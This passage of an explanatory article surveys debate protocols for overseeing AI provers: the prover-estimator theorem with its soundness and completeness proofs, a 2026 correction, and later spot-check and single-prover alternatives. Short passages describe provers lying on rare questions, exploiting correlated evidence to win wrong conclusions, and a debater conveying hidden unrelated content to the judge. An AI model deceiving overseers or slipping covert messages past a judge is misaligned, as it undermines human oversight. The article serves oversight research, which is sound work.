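The right probabilities are easy to see in this example, but the estimator needs suitable ones for any argument the prover might make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use outcome indistinguishability to prove that such probabilities exist. Under this standard, no test in a given class can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Here a case is a question and the parts of an argument, the outcomes are the true answers to those parts, and the tests are small circuits that may consult the prover.

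The prover's own choices amount to such a test. Let y be the true answer to the part it picks. Its expected profit from betting on that part is proportional to

E[s·(y − p)],

which is the difference between the test's average on the true answers and on answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities. A prover that can't tell the two apart can't profit. The proof uses this argument about twice per round, because the combined result m also comes from simulated answers. If each test has an advantage of at most δ, then over d rounds of splitting the prover gains at most about (2d + 1)·δ on top of its opening reward.

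This gives the half of the theorem known as *soundness*. Let w₀ be the weight on the opening reward. For every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

w₀·P(the prover's answer is right) + η,

where one can make η as small as desired by allowing a larger estimator.

The proof constructs the estimator by *online gradient descent*, a method that improves a set of numbers in small steps. It starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. Whenever a test that calls the prover can distinguish the true answers from the simulated ones, the next step changes the probabilities to reduce that test's advantage. The number of steps is limited, as it was for patching, so the finished estimator needs only a limited number of calls to the prover.

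In the detailed proof, the estimator's size is of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² for questions of n bits. It grows exponentially with the number of parts, q, because the estimator stores a probability for every combination of answers. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two parts and 134 million for nine. The paper's description of the estimator's advantage over its opponent as "comparable computing power" therefore holds only if the prover splits claims into very few parts.

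A more basic difficulty, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues state, is that nobody can run this gradient descent. Each step uses the true answers to the parts, and debate is needed because nobody has those answers. Developers multicalibrate a predictor by correcting it with cases whose answers are known. Here the proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and ordinary training would have to find it.

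### What an honest prover needs

An estimator that rates every argument as doubtful would defeat honest provers as well as dishonest ones. The other half of the theorem, *completeness*, guarantees that an honest prover is rewarded if it can answer every part correctly and its argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, small errors in the probabilities of the parts cause only a limited error in the probability of the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to the sensitivity analysis in scientific reviews, where reviewers drop each study in turn to see how much the conclusion changes.

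Suppose a prover correctly claims that a drug works because most of nine studies support it, and all nine do. To cast doubt on the claim, the estimator has to make at least five studies false in some of its draws. If it does this in 10% of draws, choosing the five at random, the claim looks 10% likely to be false and each study looks 5.6% likely to be false. The error in the claim is 9/5 = 1.8 times the error in each study, and this ratio, ρ, is the largest any estimator can achieve. If the argument instead requires all nine studies to be right, one false study is enough, so the estimator can cast the same doubt on the claim while being only 1.1 percentage points off on each study, and ρ rises to 9.

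A prover that always pursues the estimator's worst error is guaranteed to find one at least 1/ρ as large as the previous one. The weights therefore grow by a factor of ρ in each round to offset the shrinking errors. The table shows this for an honest prover with ρ = 2 and two rounds of splitting. In this example, the claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 60%.

| Stage | Weight | Reward if the estimator keeps its story consistent | Reward if it tells the truth after the opening |
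|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, claim rated 60% | 1/8 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| First split | 1/4 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Second split | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Human judge | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.175 | 0.175 |

In the third column, the estimator's error shrinks from 40 points to 20 and then to 10, but the judge's verdict has the full weight. In the last column, the prover earns its reward earlier, from the contradiction between the first two sets of probabilities. An honest estimator would have lost only 0.125, so the estimator loses 0.05 more by lying either way. In general, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least w₀ = 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

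### The gap in the first version

The June 2025 version had a more optimistic stability condition, under which the error in the whole claim would be smaller than the errors in its parts. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of that version, an estimator that assigns each part a 90% probability should assign the claim about 95%. This is easy to achieve when errors are independent. If each of the nine drug studies has an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that five or more are false is about 0.1%.

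But the estimator may treat the studies as failing together, just as it had to link the ten ranges in the factoring example. It can assign a 10% probability to all nine being false and 90% to all nine being true. Each study then has a 90% probability of being true, and so does the claim. The first version's condition didn't cover such an estimator, because it applied only to estimators whose probabilities stay close to the truth whatever the answers to earlier parts. Once the first study comes out false, this estimator assigns the others zero probability of being true, which is completely wrong but affects only one draw in ten.

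The corrected proof of July 2026 therefore uses each part's overall probability and allows the errors to be linked in any way. The ratio ρ can then never be below 1 for a conclusion that depends on its parts, because the estimator can always make a decisive set of parts fail together. The corrected proof allows for this by setting the weights on the basis that errors may grow by a factor of ρ at each level. The honest prover's guaranteed reward then shrinks as the argument gets deeper and more sensitive. With nine-study votes at each of ten levels, the reward is about 1/640, which is small but still much better than searching all 3.5 billion smallest parts.

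### An opponent in place of a list of groups

The main advantage over multicalibration is that nobody has to choose the groups. The tests include whatever the prover can compute, so they become stronger as the prover does. If the prover can detect that the estimator is overconfident about one company's drugs, it can earn more reward by picking those claims, even if no auditor has thought to check that group. The reward also gives the prover an incentive to use its knowledge, whereas an answerer can withhold its knowledge and still pass a group-based check.

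The guarantee is still an average over questions, so it may not deter a prover from lying on a small fraction of them. In the example with w₀ = 1/8, a prover that lies on 5% of questions loses at least 0.00625 in average reward against a good enough estimator, provided η is well below 0.00625. Deterring lies on 0.5% of questions requires an η ten times smaller and, by the proof's bound, an estimator a hundred times larger. Training would also have to detect such a small difference in reward.

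The theorem also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this by updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. The estimator also needs access to what the prover knows. When a commenter asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the prover and estimator should be similar models and that the estimator should be able to read the prover's thoughts or context. The guarantee would fail against a much stronger prover.

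Making an argument stable can require assuming that its evidence is independent. If single judgments are unreliable, a prover can support each one with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, but the protocol doesn't check that they are independent. If all nine drug studies relied on the same faulty data, the vote could be wrong and the prover would earn its reward by defending the wrong conclusion. The same happens if the human judges share a mistaken belief.

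### Criticism and later protocols

Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, since it doesn't solve the examples in the original 2020 account. Some true conclusions can be supported only by a long argument in which every step must hold, such as a mathematical proof. A debater who understands such a proof could quickly identify a wrong step if there were one, but the author of an obfuscated argument couldn't. Barnes wanted a protocol that distinguishes these two debaters, and this one doesn't reliably reward either. Irving agreed, and added that most debate experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

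Brown-Cohen later helped to design a simpler protocol that doesn't use the estimator's probabilities. In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues proved in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that random spot checks can handle the same class of stable arguments. The first debater splits a claim into parts and states an answer for each. The second debater computes ρ from the combining rule and those answers, and wins immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, it picks a part at random, with higher probabilities for parts that matter more to the conclusion.

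Suppose a claim is true only if a majority of the papers in a field support it, and two thirds supposedly do. For the claim to be false, at least a sixth of all papers must be misdescribed. A random pick from the supposed supporters has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of being one of these, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 papers supposedly support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could make it false, so ρ is 50, and the first debater would normally lose for making too delicate an argument. Over d levels, each debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, so catching one takes about ρ^d debates.

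This protocol improves on the earlier one in most respects. Its guarantee holds for every single question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments on such arguments if it has access only to the judge's answers and not to how the judge decides. The protocol weakens the case for outcome indistinguishability in debate, which was a way to show that an opponent could cope with flaws it couldn't find. For stable arguments, random checks do that far more efficiently.

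Even the second debater may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They use a single untrusted prover and a verifier that spot-checks its work. One version of their method needs about 1/ε human judgments if the conclusion stays the same no matter which fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. This condition is again a form of stability. The whole computation also has to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can split up a claim as they go.

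Judging a debate can take little human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a debate is about a computation with a million steps, each a simple logical operation, the judge has to read only about 23 bits of the transcript. One debater writes down every step and the other points to a wrong one. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden flaws.

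A correct verdict also doesn't rule out other ways a debater might influence the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that, under the 2024 protocol, a debater can win honestly while choosing its statements to convey something unrelated to the question.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) criticises the theory for analysing a game whose rules and judge the debaters already know. A winning strategy may exist without training ever finding it, and the same problem arises with a gradient descent that nobody can run. In the paper's model, the debaters must learn how the judge decides by observing its verdicts. The paper gives cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

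Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. For debate, they construct problems that a learner could solve with ten mistakes if every verdict were right, but where k wrong verdicts lead to on the order of 10k mistakes. Ten can be replaced by any fixed number, so a prover may often be wrong even if the judge training it rarely is.
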